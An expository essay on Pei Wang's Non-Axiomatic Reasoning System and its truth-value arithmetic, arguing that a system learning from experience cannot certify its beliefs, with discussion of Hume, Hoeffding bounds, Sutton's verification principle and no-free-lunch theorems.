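# Non-axiomatic reasoning: why learning systems cannot certify their knowledge, and what follows for consistency checks and plans

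## Non-axiomatic reasoning and the measurement of belief by evidence

In non-axiomatic reasoning, every learned belief stays open to revision. An axiom is a statement that a system treats as true and never revises. A mathematician can derive theorems from axioms, but a system that learns from experience may have none to start from. Each belief in a non-axiomatic system therefore has a measure of the evidence for and against it, which changes as new evidence comes in. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked on this idea since the 1980s. His design for such a system is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which uses Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL).

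The design of NARS is based on the claim that a system that learns from experience can always meet evidence against what it believes. Such a system can never certify a belief, meaning establish that the belief is correct and that no future evidence will overturn it. NARS is convenient for examining this claim because Wang built it into the system's arithmetic, where a reader can check what it means.

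### Three kinds of reasoning system

According to Wang's 2007 paper *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, an axiomatic system starts from a fixed set of true axioms, applies a fixed set of truth-preserving rules, and has no contradictions among its axioms and theorems. Truth-preserving rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. His example is the system of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Such a system is closed because everything it can prove is already implicit in its axioms and rules.

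Wang's (1995) doctoral dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, had set a stricter standard. It also requires that the axioms suffice to answer every legitimate question, that the memory hold every intermediate result, and that an algorithm reach each answer before its deadline. *Principia Mathematica* fails that test, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of its kind cannot prove every true statement it can express. Wang's Inheritance Logic, a much smaller system, passes. It takes a finite list of statements such as "a robin is a kind of bird" and "a bird is a kind of animal", adds whatever follows by chaining them together, and receives no new information after that. It can answer every question yes or no by looking in the completed list, and it counts anything missing from the list as false.

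In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls these strict systems pure-axiomatic and distinguishes them from two other kinds. A semi-axiomatic system, such as a non-monotonic logic, drops some of the classical assumptions and keeps the rest. In classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but a non-monotonic reasoner that has concluded that Tweety flies, because birds fly, withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. By Wang's account, non-monotonic logic still keeps most of the classical apparatus. A non-axiomatic system drops all the classical assumptions, and Wang's example is NARS.

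In the course notes *Reasoning System and Logic*, Wang objects to repairing classical logic one fault at a time because each repair relies on its own special assumptions, which conflict when a designer tries to combine the repairs. The problems that have prompted these repairs include uncertainty, the justification of induction and the explosion in the number of possible inferences. Wang traces them all to the fact that logicians developed mathematical logic as a foundation for mathematics and idealised reasoning to suit that purpose.

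The border between the second kind of system and NARS is less sharp than the labels suggest. "Semi-axiomatic" is Wang's term, and he applies it very broadly, to non-classical logics and much of machine learning. In the 2007 paper he had named non-monotonic systems and reasoning systems that learn as examples of open systems that are not axiomatic. The classification seems best read as a scale of how many classical assumptions a designer has given up. It does not by itself show that giving up all of them is better than giving up some.

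### The Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources

Wang goes to the end of the scale because of the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR), which holds that the system is finite, works in real time, and is open to any input. The dissertation presents AIKR as one half of a definition of intelligence and adaptation to the environment as the other. Each part of AIKR excludes designs common in computer science.

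*Finite* means that the system has a constant capacity for processing information. Every machine is finite, but many theoretical models ignore this. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a tape as long as any calculation needs. Practical systems often leave the problem to a person. When a user tries to write a file to a full disk, the user decides what to delete, as Wang observes in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Under AIKR, the system has to manage the shortage itself, which includes deciding what to forget.

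*Real time* means that a new task can arrive at any moment, with its own time limit. This excludes procedures whose running time doesn't adjust to that limit. An algorithm that takes three seconds gives no answer to a user who can wait only two, and no better answer to a user who can wait longer. A system under AIKR needs to have some answer ready early and improve it for as long as time allows.

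*Open* means that the content of the input is unrestricted. The system may not reject a sentence because it conflicts with an existing belief, or a question because no certain answer is available. The form of the input can still be restricted. A system without a camera cannot take in pictures, and NARS accepts only sentences that its formal language can express.

AIKR assumes that a system's resources are insufficient, which is stronger than assuming that they are limited. Nearly every program has limited resources, but its designer normally confines it to tasks for which those resources are enough. A system under AIKR must also attempt tasks for which they are not. One consequence is that the completed list of Inheritance Logic has no counterpart here. *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) points out that the system may lack the resources to draw every conclusion its experience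 supports, and that its conclusions need not settle into a stable set, since new experience keeps coming.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who have proposed a rival definition of intelligence, object that including resource limits in the definition is superfluous or simply wrong. They argue that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent, and that nobody would rate a rat with human abilities above a human because the rat's brain was smaller. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with and without resource limits differ in kind, and that a limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. The dispute is largely about what the word "intelligence" should mean. Even if Legg and Hutter are right about that, AIKR would still fairly describe the position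 of any actual learning system, and the claim about certification depends only on that description.

### What can change and what stays fixed

The object level of NARS contains the system's beliefs, meaning whatever it has received as input or derived by inference. All of these can change, and Wang is explicit that this includes the input, so a sentence that a user types in gets no protected status. The meta level contains the grammar of the language, the inference rules and the formulas that compute how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. These come from the designer, and the system's experience does not alter them.

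Wang does not object to describing the meta level axiomatically. The specification builds NAL using set theory, first-order predicate logic and Inheritance Logic, all of which are axiomatic. He also allows NARS to contain subsystems that it treats as axiomatic, as a person might when doing arithmetic.

The name "non-axiomatic" is slightly misleading, because the system has permanent rules that a critic could fairly call axioms. But these rules contain no statements about birds, users or tomorrow's weather. They fix how evidence bears on such statements, and the system learns the statements themselves from experience. The name is therefore accurate for what the system has learned, and the claim that no belief can be certified applies only to those learned statements.

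### From a master's thesis to a textbook

The rules stay fixed while a given system runs, but Wang and his collaborators have revised them over four decades. Wang says in his dissertation that almost all the ideas were already in his 1986 master's thesis at Peking University. That summer he joined the team translating Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into Chinese and wrote to Hofstadter, which led to a doctorate under him at Indiana University. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, his annotated list of publications, dates a description of version 2.2 of NARS to 1993. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, an early paper in his dispute with the Bayesian approach, appeared the same year. *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic* (Wang, 1994) described the core of the logic in detail, and the dissertation followed in 1995 with version 3.0.

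Two books in English came next, *Rigid Flexibility* in 2006 and *Non-Axiomatic Logic* in 2013. The second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (Wang, 2025) appeared in September 2025 and expands what had been a set of lecture notes into a 360-page textbook. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a monograph in Chinese, published in 2026. The logic has grown in layers, each adding new kinds of sentence and new rules. The 2010 specification had eight layers, and *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, lists nine, with self-monitoring as the last.

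The two main open-source implementations are OpenNARS, the open-source version of Wang's own project, and OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a more pragmatic redesign. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes the language and logic of OpenNARS as relatively stable and its control mechanism, which decides which inferences to carry out, as still under study. Hammer and Lofthouse, in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, gave ONA a control process that responds to events and separated reasoning about perception and action from reasoning about meanings.

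Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, tested ONA against Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, on Space Invaders, Pong and a simulated robot on a grid. The two did about equally well when the current observation contained everything relevant to the next move, and ONA did better when it did not. The results on these small tasks show that a system built this way can learn, but they have little bearing on the philosophical claim. ONA remains in use. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) ran every candidate problem for its benchmark through ONA and kept only those on which ONA's output matched the known answer.

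### What counts as evidence

The simplest statement in NAL has the form S → P, which reads roughly as "S is a kind of P", as in "bird → animal". The arrow stands for a relation called inheritance, and the specification gives it just two properties. Every term inherits from itself, and if S inherits from M and M inherits from P, then S inherits from P.

We can test such a statement using the extensions and intensions of its terms. The *extension* of a term is the set of terms that are kinds of it, so the extension of "bird" might contain "robin" and "penguin". The *intension* of a term is the set of terms that it is a kind of, so the intension of "bird" might contain "animal" and "moving thing". Extension and intension correspond loosely to a term's instances and properties. In the idealised Inheritance Logic, S → P is true exactly when everything in the extension of S is also in the extension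 of P or, equivalently, when everything in the intension of P is also in the intension of S.

NAL relaxes this from all to some. Each term in the extension of S, and each term in the intension of P, becomes a test of the statement. An instance of S that is also an instance of P is positive evidence, and an instance of S that is not an instance of P is negative evidence. In the same way, a property of P that S shares is positive evidence and a property of P that S lacks is negative. Writing ext and int for the two sets, and bars for the number of members, the amounts of evidence are:

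w+ = |ext(S) ∩ ext(P)| + |int(P) ∩ int(S)|

w− = |ext(S) − ext(P)| + |int(P) − int(S)|

w = w+ + w−

Suppose a system is evaluating the statement "bird → flyer", and in its experience robins and sparrows are birds and flyers, penguins are birds but not flyers, and both birds and flyers are moving things. Robin, sparrow and the shared property of being a moving thing are positive evidence, and penguin is negative evidence, so w+ = 3, w− = 1 and w = 4. This count leaves out the terms "bird" and "flyer" themselves, which belong trivially to their own extension and intension.

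The definition also settles which observations are irrelevant, which has been a hard problem elsewhere. In predicate logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe would seem to confirm it. This is Carl Hempel's raven paradox. The lecture notes *Evidence and Uncertainty* count black ravens as evidence for the statement, ravens of other colours as evidence against it, and things that are not ravens as no evidence at all. NAL can ignore non-ravens because it counts evidence for each statement separately, starting from that statement's own subject and predicate. A single white raven, which would refute the universal statement in predicate logic, is in NAL one unit of negative evidence, weighed against all the black ravens the system has met.

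### Frequency, confidence and the constant k

From these amounts Wang defines two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of the evidence that is positive:

f = w+/w

*Confidence* measures how much evidence stands behind the frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1:

c = w/(w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, and the pair ⟨f, c⟩ is the truth-value of the statement. With k = 1, the four units of evidence on "bird → flyer" give f = 3/4 and c = 4/5, so its truth-value is ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩.

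A system that has to choose between answers needs to record the amount of evidence for each, as well as its frequency. Three successes out of four and three thousand out of four thousand both give a frequency of 0.75, but one more counterexample lowers the first to 0.60 and barely changes the second. Wang argues that a judgment confirmed by a thousand tests should beat one confirmed by a single test, even though both have a frequency of 1.

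Wang measures confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing the present amount of evidence by the amount there will be once k more units have arrived, a point he calls the near future. In the example, one more unit will make five, and the present four are 80 percent of five. He doesn't divide by all the evidence there will ever be because an open system faces an unlimited future, and any finite amount divided by an infinite one is 0. The near future is measured in evidence rather than time, so it may take a second or a year to arrive.

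The specification calls k a "personality parameter" and offers no best value. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, gives 1 as the usual choice. The same four units of evidence yield a confidence of 0.80 with k = 1 but only about 0.29 with k = 10, so a confidence figure can't be interpreted without knowing k. The choice of k has little effect on comparisons of confidence within one system, because every belief uses the same k and the order of the beliefs stays the same.

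High confidence means that new evidence will change a belief's frequency less. It does not mean that the belief is more likely to be true, or that its frequency is close to some real underlying value. Wang insists on this distinction, which separates his measure of confidence from a probability about a probability.

### The near future as an interval

The same constant gives a second way to express a truth-value. If the next k units of evidence are all negative, the frequency will fall to

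l = w+/(w + k)

and if they are all positive it will rise to

u = (w+ + k)/(w + k)

For "bird → flyer" these are 3/5 and 4/5, so the frequency will lie between 0.60 and 0.80 after the next unit of evidence, whatever it is. Wang calls this range the *frequency interval*. Its width, which he calls *ignorance*, is k/(w + k) = 1 − c, or 0.20 here. Confidence and ignorance therefore always add up to 1.

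The interval bounds the frequency only for the next k units of evidence. It is not a margin of error around a true long-run frequency, and Wang notes that the frequency may never settle on a limit, or may settle on one outside the interval. In the example, ten penguin-like cases in a row would lower the frequency from 3/4 to 3/14, about 0.21, far below the lower bound of 0.60.

Sometimes a system needs one number instead of two, for instance to choose among several candidate answers to "what is a flyer?". For this NAL uses *expectation*, a prediction of how often experience will confirm the statement in the near future:

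e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

The expectation is the midpoint of the frequency interval. It pulls the frequency toward 0.5, more strongly when confidence is low. The belief at ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩ has an expectation of 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.70.

The choice of k matters more here than it did for confidence. Suppose the answer in the bird example, with three successes out of four, has a rival with a single unit of evidence, which is positive. With k = 1, the rival has the higher expectation, 0.75 to 0.70. With k = 2, the two tie at about 0.67. With k = 3, the better-tested answer is ahead, 0.64 to 0.63. Two systems with identical experience can thus give different answers to the same question, which makes "personality" a fair word for the difference, and NAL gives no way to settle which system has the right k.

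### Why confidence never reaches 1

Since k is positive, w + k is larger than w, so c stays below 1 for every finite amount of evidence. Solving for w gives w = kc/(1 − c). With k = 1, a confidence of 0.99 requires 99 units of evidence and 0.999 requires 999, while a confidence of exactly 1 would require division by zero. The table holds the frequency at 0.75 and k at 1, and increases the evidence tenfold at each step.

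| Units of evidence (w) | Positive (w+) | Confidence (c) | Frequency interval | Expectation (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.600 to 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.976 | 0.732 to 0.756 | 0.744 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.9975 | 0.7481 to 0.7506 | 0.7494 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.99975 | 0.74981 to 0.75006 | 0.74994 |

The interval narrows at every step but never closes, so a further unit of evidence can always move the frequency a little. The value c = 1, which Wang calls *full evidence*, would mean that no future evidence could change the belief. He uses it in the meta-language, where ⟨1, 1⟩ corresponds to plain truth in Inheritance Logic and serves as a limiting case when he designs rules. No belief in the system can have this value, because the grammar restricts confidence to numbers strictly between 0 and 1, while frequency may be any number from 0 to 1 inclusive. The value c = 0 means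 no evidence, and the system has no need to store such a belief.

The formula expresses the claim that learned beliefs cannot be certified and makes the system conform to it, but it does not support the claim. c stays below 1 because of how Wang defined it, and he chose that definition because he had already assumed an open system. Another designer could choose a measure that reaches 1 after a thousand confirmations and stays there.

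### Where the stored numbers come from

NARS mostly does not calculate truth-values by counting cases in its memory. Wang stresses that the definitions explain what a truth-value means, not how to calculate one. A belief at ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩ is as well supported as if it had passed three of four tests, however the numbers actually arose. Xu compares this to a physical unit, which is defined by a standard even though nobody compares every measured object with that standard.

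The truth-value of an input sentence comes from a user, a sensor or another computer, or from a default when a user leaves the numbers out. For a derived sentence, a formula attached to the inference rule computes the truth-value from those of the premises. Suppose a system holds both "robin → bird" and "bird → animal" at ⟨1, 0.9⟩. The deduction rule concludes "robin → animal". It multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency and all four numbers to get the new confidence, which gives ⟨1, 0.81⟩. The system has never tested a case of this conclusion, but with k = 1 its truth-value is equivalent to about 4.3 units of evidence, so amounts of evidence need not be whole numbers.

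Induction gives weaker conclusions. From "robin → bird" and "robin → flyer", both again at ⟨1, 0.9⟩, the system derives "bird → flyer" at about ⟨1, 0.45⟩. Wang explains in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that one shared instance provides at most one unit of evidence, so the confidence would only approach 0.5 even if both premises approached complete certainty. To reach higher confidence, the system must use its revision rule to pool evidence from other instances.

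The weak point in this arrangement is the input. If a user enters a sentence at ⟨1, 0.9⟩, a system with k = 1 treats it as though nine tests had all succeeded, whether or not anyone ran them. The logic cannot check the figure when it arrives and can only let later evidence count against it. Nine units of contrary evidence from an independent source would lower the frequency to 0.5.

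## Why knowledge learned from experience cannot be certified

The confidence formula presupposes an open system, so the case against certifying learned beliefs has to come from outside the formula. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, makes it in one step. If a statement counted as true only when no new knowledge could threaten it, a system under AIKR could never call any statement true, because in an open system "all knowledge can be challenged by future experience". This is quick, and it leaves open why the system could not protect itself with a check of its own. A fuller version of the argument has five premises:

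1. At any moment, the system's evidence is finite and comes from the past.
2. The system's beliefs make claims about cases that it has not yet met.
3. Finite evidence about past cases does not entail such claims.
4. The system is open, so it cannot rule out input that conflicts with a belief.
5. Any check that the system runs on a belief relies on further learned beliefs or on assumptions.

A learning system cannot certify a belief, because finite past evidence does not establish that the belief is correct, and the system remains open to new evidence that may contradict it. An extra check does not help if the check itself rests on something uncertified.

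A learned belief can be true and can survive for as long as the system runs, but the system cannot establish this in advance. For Wang, a system can still believe that a statement is "true", in the sense that it acts on the expectation that experience will confirm it. Some beliefs are also less doubtful than others. A robot that has opened the same door a thousand times, for example, has good reason to expect the door to open again.

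### Past evidence and future cases

The first premise is hard to dispute, because a system that has run for a finite time with finite sensors has received a finite amount of input. Experiments add to that input, but any result the system can use is already part of its past experience. Knowledge that a designer installs at the start rests either on the designer's own past evidence or on an assumption. If anything, the premise overstates how much evidence a system can use. *NARS as an AGI*, a set of Wang's course notes, points out that a system short of resources cannot consider all of its past experience when it evaluates a conclusion.

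The second premise has exceptions. A system can check "All twelve eggs in this box are intact" completely, because the set is closed. NARS's own truth-values are a more awkward exception. According to the same notes, a truth-value is "fully defined on available evidence, without any assumption about future evidence". Read literally, "bird → flyer" at ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩ means that three of four units of evidence were positive, and no bird observed later can make that false.

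The difficulty goes away once the system uses the belief. To decide whether a bird will escape if it opens the cage, the system has to use its record to predict what a bird it has not yet tested will do. The expectation formula turns the record into this kind of prediction. So the premise holds for beliefs used as grounds for action, which is their purpose in a learning system. A system that kept its beliefs only as records could perhaps certify more of them, but it could not use them to predict anything.

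### Hume's dilemma and Russell's chicken

The third premise comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. To get from "every raven so far was black" to "the next raven will be black", a reasoner needs the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains why neither deduction nor experience can justify this principle. Deduction cannot prove it, because a world in which ravens start to hatch white involves no contradiction. Its past success cannot support it either, because projecting that success into the future already assumes the principle.

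Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then one day wrings its neck. If the chicken reasoned in NAL with k = 1, then after 100 feedings its belief that the man brings food would stand at ⟨1, 0.99⟩, with an expectation of 0.995. The arithmetic is correct and the evidence was plentiful and all positive, yet the belief failed in the case that mattered most. If the chicken had survived, its expectation would have dropped only to about 0.985, and it would have walked up to the man again, because a count of evidence does not measure how much harm a mistake would do.

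Russell commented that more refined views about the uniformity of nature would have been useful to the chicken. This is advice about forming better beliefs, and it fits the five premises well. A chicken that had watched what happened to older chickens would have had a much better belief about the man, though that belief would still not have been certified.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* covers several replies to Hume, including Peter Strawson's view that the problem rests on a conceptual misunderstanding and Max Black's self-supporting justification of induction. Either could be right without affecting the third premise, because both argue that induction is reasonable, not that evidence entails its conclusions. Ray Solomonoff's theory of optimal prediction assumes that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, and a Bayesian needs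 prior probabilities that the data do not supply.

Finite evidence can refute a general claim, as a single penguin refutes the claim that all birds fly. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on the argument that observation can refute a general statement but never verify it. So the third premise does not stop a system from certifying a refutation. The obstacle is that the system must first establish that the animal was a bird and that it could not fly, and it has to learn both.

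### Systems that refuse contrary input

The fourth premise is that the system is open, but a designer can build one that is not. The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard for linking data on the web, comes close to being such a system in one respect. *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (Rodriguez, 2018) describes it as monotonic, meaning that no later assertion can make an earlier one false. RDF also makes an open-world assumption, which means that it does not treat a missing statement as false. This is a weaker kind of openness than Wang's, because it lets the system add statements but not retract them.

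Certifying a belief means guaranteeing both that it is correct and that it will not be overturned. A designer who protects a system's beliefs from being overturned secures only the second guarantee and gives up on the first. For example, if someone tells the system that a shop opens on Sundays and the shop later stops doing so, the system keeps the old statement, and customers who rely on it find the shop closed.

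In NARS, a false statement that a user enters with high confidence can also overturn a correct belief. The possibility of contrary input therefore means that the system cannot treat a belief as settled, but it gives no particular reason to think the belief is mistaken.

A critic might accept this argument but think it matters little, because an error that cannot be ruled out may still be extremely unlikely, and statistics offers ways to estimate how unlikely it is.

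### What a statistical guarantee requires

According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a non-axiomatic system can neither reach absolute truth nor know how far its beliefs are from it. Statisticians might object to the second claim, because much of their work is estimating that distance.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is a good test because it assumes so little. Suppose a system takes n yes-or-no samples from a source whose true rate of "yes" is p, and observes a rate p̂. If the samples are independent, then for any margin ε:

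P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 1,000 samples, ε is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A delivery robot that finds 900 of 1,000 doors unlocked can estimate that the true rate is between 85.7 and 94.3 percent, using a method whose intervals miss the true rate at most 5 percent of the time.

This guarantee is useful, but it falls short of certification because it can miss one time in twenty. The robot can cut the chance of a miss to one in a million by accepting a margin of about 8.5 points. It can cut the chance to zero only by making the empty claim that the rate lies between 0 and 100 percent.

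The conditions, independence and stability, matter more than the percentage. Suppose a caretaker locks or unlocks whole corridors at a time, so that the 1,000 readings come in ten batches of 100 identical ones. The robot then effectively has ten independent samples, and its margin is about 43 points. If the rate drifts while the samples stay independent, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it bounds the average rate over the sampling period. The robot can apply that bound to tomorrow's doors only if the source stays the same.

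The robot cannot verify that the source does not change. It can compare the first 500 doors with the last 500, but each half gives its own rate only to within about 6 points, so the comparison might miss a modest drift. More fundamentally, a source that never changes and a source that changes at sample 1,001 can produce identical data up to sample 1,000, so no test on those data can tell them apart. The robot may sensibly reason that caretakers seldom change their habits, but this is another learned belief about the future.

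Sometimes a person can enforce the conditions. An auditor with a fixed archive of 50,000 invoices can draw 1,000 at random, returning each one before the next draw. This makes the samples independent, and the archive does not change. The resulting guarantee is about as strong as an empirical guarantee can be, but it does not cover invoices written later, and it depends on the random number generator working as the auditor believes.

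Other results require no conditions on the source, and these look like a more serious challenge. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, combines the advice of several predictors and shifts weight toward those that have done well. Over 1,000 rounds with ten predictors, a suitably tuned version makes at most about 34 more mistakes in expectation than the best of the ten, whatever the sequence of events. But this only limits how much worse Hedge does than the best predictor, so if all ten are wrong half the time, Hedge may be wrong about half the time too. The theorem is also about the algorithm, so it belongs to the meta level and doesn't certify any of the algorithm's individual predictions.

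Wang's remark about distance from the truth therefore seems too strong. A system can know how far its estimate is likely to be from the truth, given conditions that it has good reason to accept, but it cannot certify those conditions from its own data.

### Sutton's verification principle

The robot's belief about the caretaker illustrates the fifth premise, that every check relies on something learned or assumed. This premise might seem to conflict with the Verification Principle, which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which systems learn from rewards), proposed in his note *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (November 2001). According to the principle, an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself.

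Sutton's examples show that a system may verify some of its knowledge but not the rest. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, verified that a move was good by searching through the positions that could follow. It could not search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions where it stopped with a function that people had tuned and the program never assessed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon did assess and improve its own scoring function. A hand-built database such as CYC does much worse. It may contain "birds have wings", but it has no way to find out whether they do. Sutton's practical concern was that if people have to find and correct the errors, the system cannot grow beyond what people can monitor and understand.

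In a note from the previous day, Sutton (2001) explains what verification involves. It is easy to write down that the lunchroom is one floor below, but to verify it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs and recognising the lunchroom, and a separate test of whether it has arrived. Sutton thought that the robots of the time typically lacked such tests. A robot might classify something as a doorway, fail to get through it, and never use the failure to correct its later judgments about doorways. He suggests sitting as a test for chairs. A robot that can measure its success at sitting can improve its own detector of things to sit on without anyone labelling chairs for it.

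None of this certifies what the robot knows about chairs. A successful attempt shows only that the chair held this robot on this occasion. The chair may still collapse tomorrow, and whether an attempt counts as successful depends on sensors and on a threshold that somebody chose or the robot learned. "Verify" in the Verification Principle is therefore better read as "keep testing" than as "certify". If it meant "certify", the principle would imply that no AI system could know anything about chairs. Sutton also writes of improving and maintaining the detector, which would make little sense if its knowledge were already beyond correction.

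Knowledge of chess comes closer to certification than knowledge of chairs, because chess has fixed and complete rules and chairs have no equivalent. A search that reached checkmate against every possible defence would certify a forced win relative to those rules. In most positions, Deep Blue lacked only the resources for such a search.

Later researchers in this tradition have tried to express an agent's knowledge as many predictions about its environment and its own behaviour. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) discusses this approach, called predictive knowledge. Such predictions are well suited to continued testing because each relevant experience can count for or against them. Checks can also support one another. For example, two thermometers of different makes that agree are better evidence than either alone, even though either could be wrong.

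Sutton's principle exposes a weakness in NARS. NARS can revise a user's claim that "birds have wings" when contrary evidence arrives, but it may be unable to observe a bird. Sutton wants a system that can gather the evidence itself. The fifth premise applies to both designs, but a system that can run its own tests will probably find its mistakes sooner.

### Proofs and the world

A mathematical proof is the best candidate for a check that relies on nothing learned. Euclid's axioms entail that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and no future measurement can change that, so the third premise does not apply here. Horgan's *Is Mathematics, like Science, Pluralistic?* quotes the mathematician Timothy Chow, who holds that virtually all professional mathematicians agree there is an objectively true answer to whether a theorem provably follows from given axioms.

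A proof, however, certifies a result only if the axioms are true. Wolfram Science's *The Notion of Truth* describes a derived result as only "as true as the axioms we started from". *Intuition and Observation* (2023) treats how mathematicians know the axioms as a separate question from how they know what follows from what. A proof establishes only what follows. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot even prove its own consistency.

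A learner that acts in the world also has to know whether the axioms fit the situation it is in. On a globe, a line drawn from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Euclid's theorem that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees is still true, because his axioms do not describe the surface of a sphere, but a navigator who relied on it there would go wrong. The navigator has to learn by measurement whether a surface is flat enough for Euclid's axioms, and all five premises apply to that knowledge.

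Wang's design for NARS reflects this division. In his course notes *Artificial General Intelligence*, the system can introduce abstract notions with no grounding in its experience and build an axiomatic theory around them. Inside the theory, statements are true or false and inference is theorem proving. NARS can represent the theory's propositions and truth-values as terms, like "bird", and the theory's inference rules as implication statements. The system can then believe that a proposition is "true in Euclidean geometry". To use the theory on a practical problem, the system needs an interpretation that maps the abstract notions to concrete concepts, for instance "straight line" to a stretched string.

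Suppose NARS believes at ⟨1, 0.99⟩ that the statement "the angles of a triangle sum to 180°" is true in Euclidean geometry. Within the theory, the statement is true without qualification. The 0.99 measures the system's evidence that the statement is true in the theory. That evidence may come from the system's own derivation or from a user. In the terms of Wang's notes, the statement is analytic with respect to the theory's assumptions, while the belief about it is empirical.

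The distinction matters because a statement can have overwhelming evidence and no proof. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next. A system with k = 1 that had tested all the earlier cases would have given the conjecture a frequency of 1 and a confidence of about 0.999999999, but it should still not have called it a theorem.

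NARS does not store analytic truths, the definitions and theorems of Inheritance Logic, as beliefs. But in the NAL specification, Wang allows a rule to use one as an implicit premise at ⟨1, r⟩, where r is a "reliance factor" from 0 to 1. He needs the factor because experience can make a compound term's meaning differ from its definition; a blackboard, for example, may be green. Even when r is 1, the conclusion is no more certain than the empirical premise. Deduction from an analytic premise at ⟨1, 1⟩ and an empirical one at ⟨1, 0.9⟩ gives ⟨1, 0.9⟩.

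### The charge of self-refutation

A critic will ask whether AIKR itself is certain. If it is, it looks like a counterexample to the claim that a system cannot certify anything it learns. If it is not, it seems a poor foundation for a theory.

The reply separates two claims. The first is that if a system meets the five premises, it cannot certify its learned beliefs. Anyone can check this by reasoning from the definitions, as with a theorem, so it is not one of the learned beliefs that the argument covers. The second is that some actual system, a robot or a person, meets the premises. This claim is empirical, so the argument does apply to it, and nobody can certify it. That is no reason to think it false. Every machine so far has had finite memory, and designers regularly encounter input they did not foresee.

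Wang seems to view his own work in a similar way. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he classes his theory as empirical rather than formal, and says we cannot expect a perfect theory of intelligence, only one better than existing theories. He also accepts that different assumptions about knowledge and resources justify different models of rationality, each for situations where its assumptions roughly hold. He recommends ordinary computer science where knowledge and resources are sufficient.

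A more precise version of the objection still holds, because Wang built AIKR into the fixed rules of NARS and the system never reconsiders it. AIKR is therefore an axiom of the design, and defending it requires comparing the consequences of wrongly assuming that a domain is open or closed. If the designer treats a closed domain such as noughts and crosses as open, the system keeps gathering evidence on settled questions. Treating an open domain as closed is usually worse, because the system may hold on to a false belief whatever it observes. This is not always so, since a program that just looks up the right move in noughts and crosses will do better than NARS.

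### Scepticism, fallibilism and no free lunch

The argument about certification depends only on the claim that past evidence does not entail a prediction. This claim is weaker than scepticism about induction, which holds that past evidence gives no reason to prefer one prediction to another. Scholars disagree about whether Hume was a sceptic. Xinli Wang (2001) argues in *Hume Is Not a Skeptic about Induction* that Hume wanted to replace the traditional logical justification of induction with an epistemic one, and that Hume's language misled readers.

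Pei Wang answers the sceptic in *NARS as an AGI* by changing the standard of validity. Under his standard, a conclusion is valid if the available evidence supports it, even if later experience contradicts it. The sceptic can fairly object that this does not explain why such conclusions should do better than guesses, but the argument that learned knowledge cannot be certified does not depend on an explanation.

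Fallibilism, a view associated with Charles Sanders Peirce, is closer to this argument. Fallibilists hold that people can have knowledge without certainty and that their beliefs might always turn out to be mistaken. Wang relates his approach to the pragmatism of Peirce, William James and John Dewey. But some fallibilists also doubt arithmetic, while the argument here does not apply to theorems taken relative to their axioms. The argument also has a consequence for engineers that fallibilism leaves unstated: adding a verification module to a learning system will not produce certified beliefs, because the module needs learned beliefs or assumptions of its own.

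The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996, are easier to confuse with the argument because they also concern cases outside the data. Suppose a learner must label four objects "yes" or "no" and has seen the correct labels of three. Two complete labellings fit what it has seen, and they differ on the fourth object. Any prediction for that object is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so every learner scores 50 percent on average if both get equal weight. Wolpert showed more generally that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data, averaged evenly over all possible targets.

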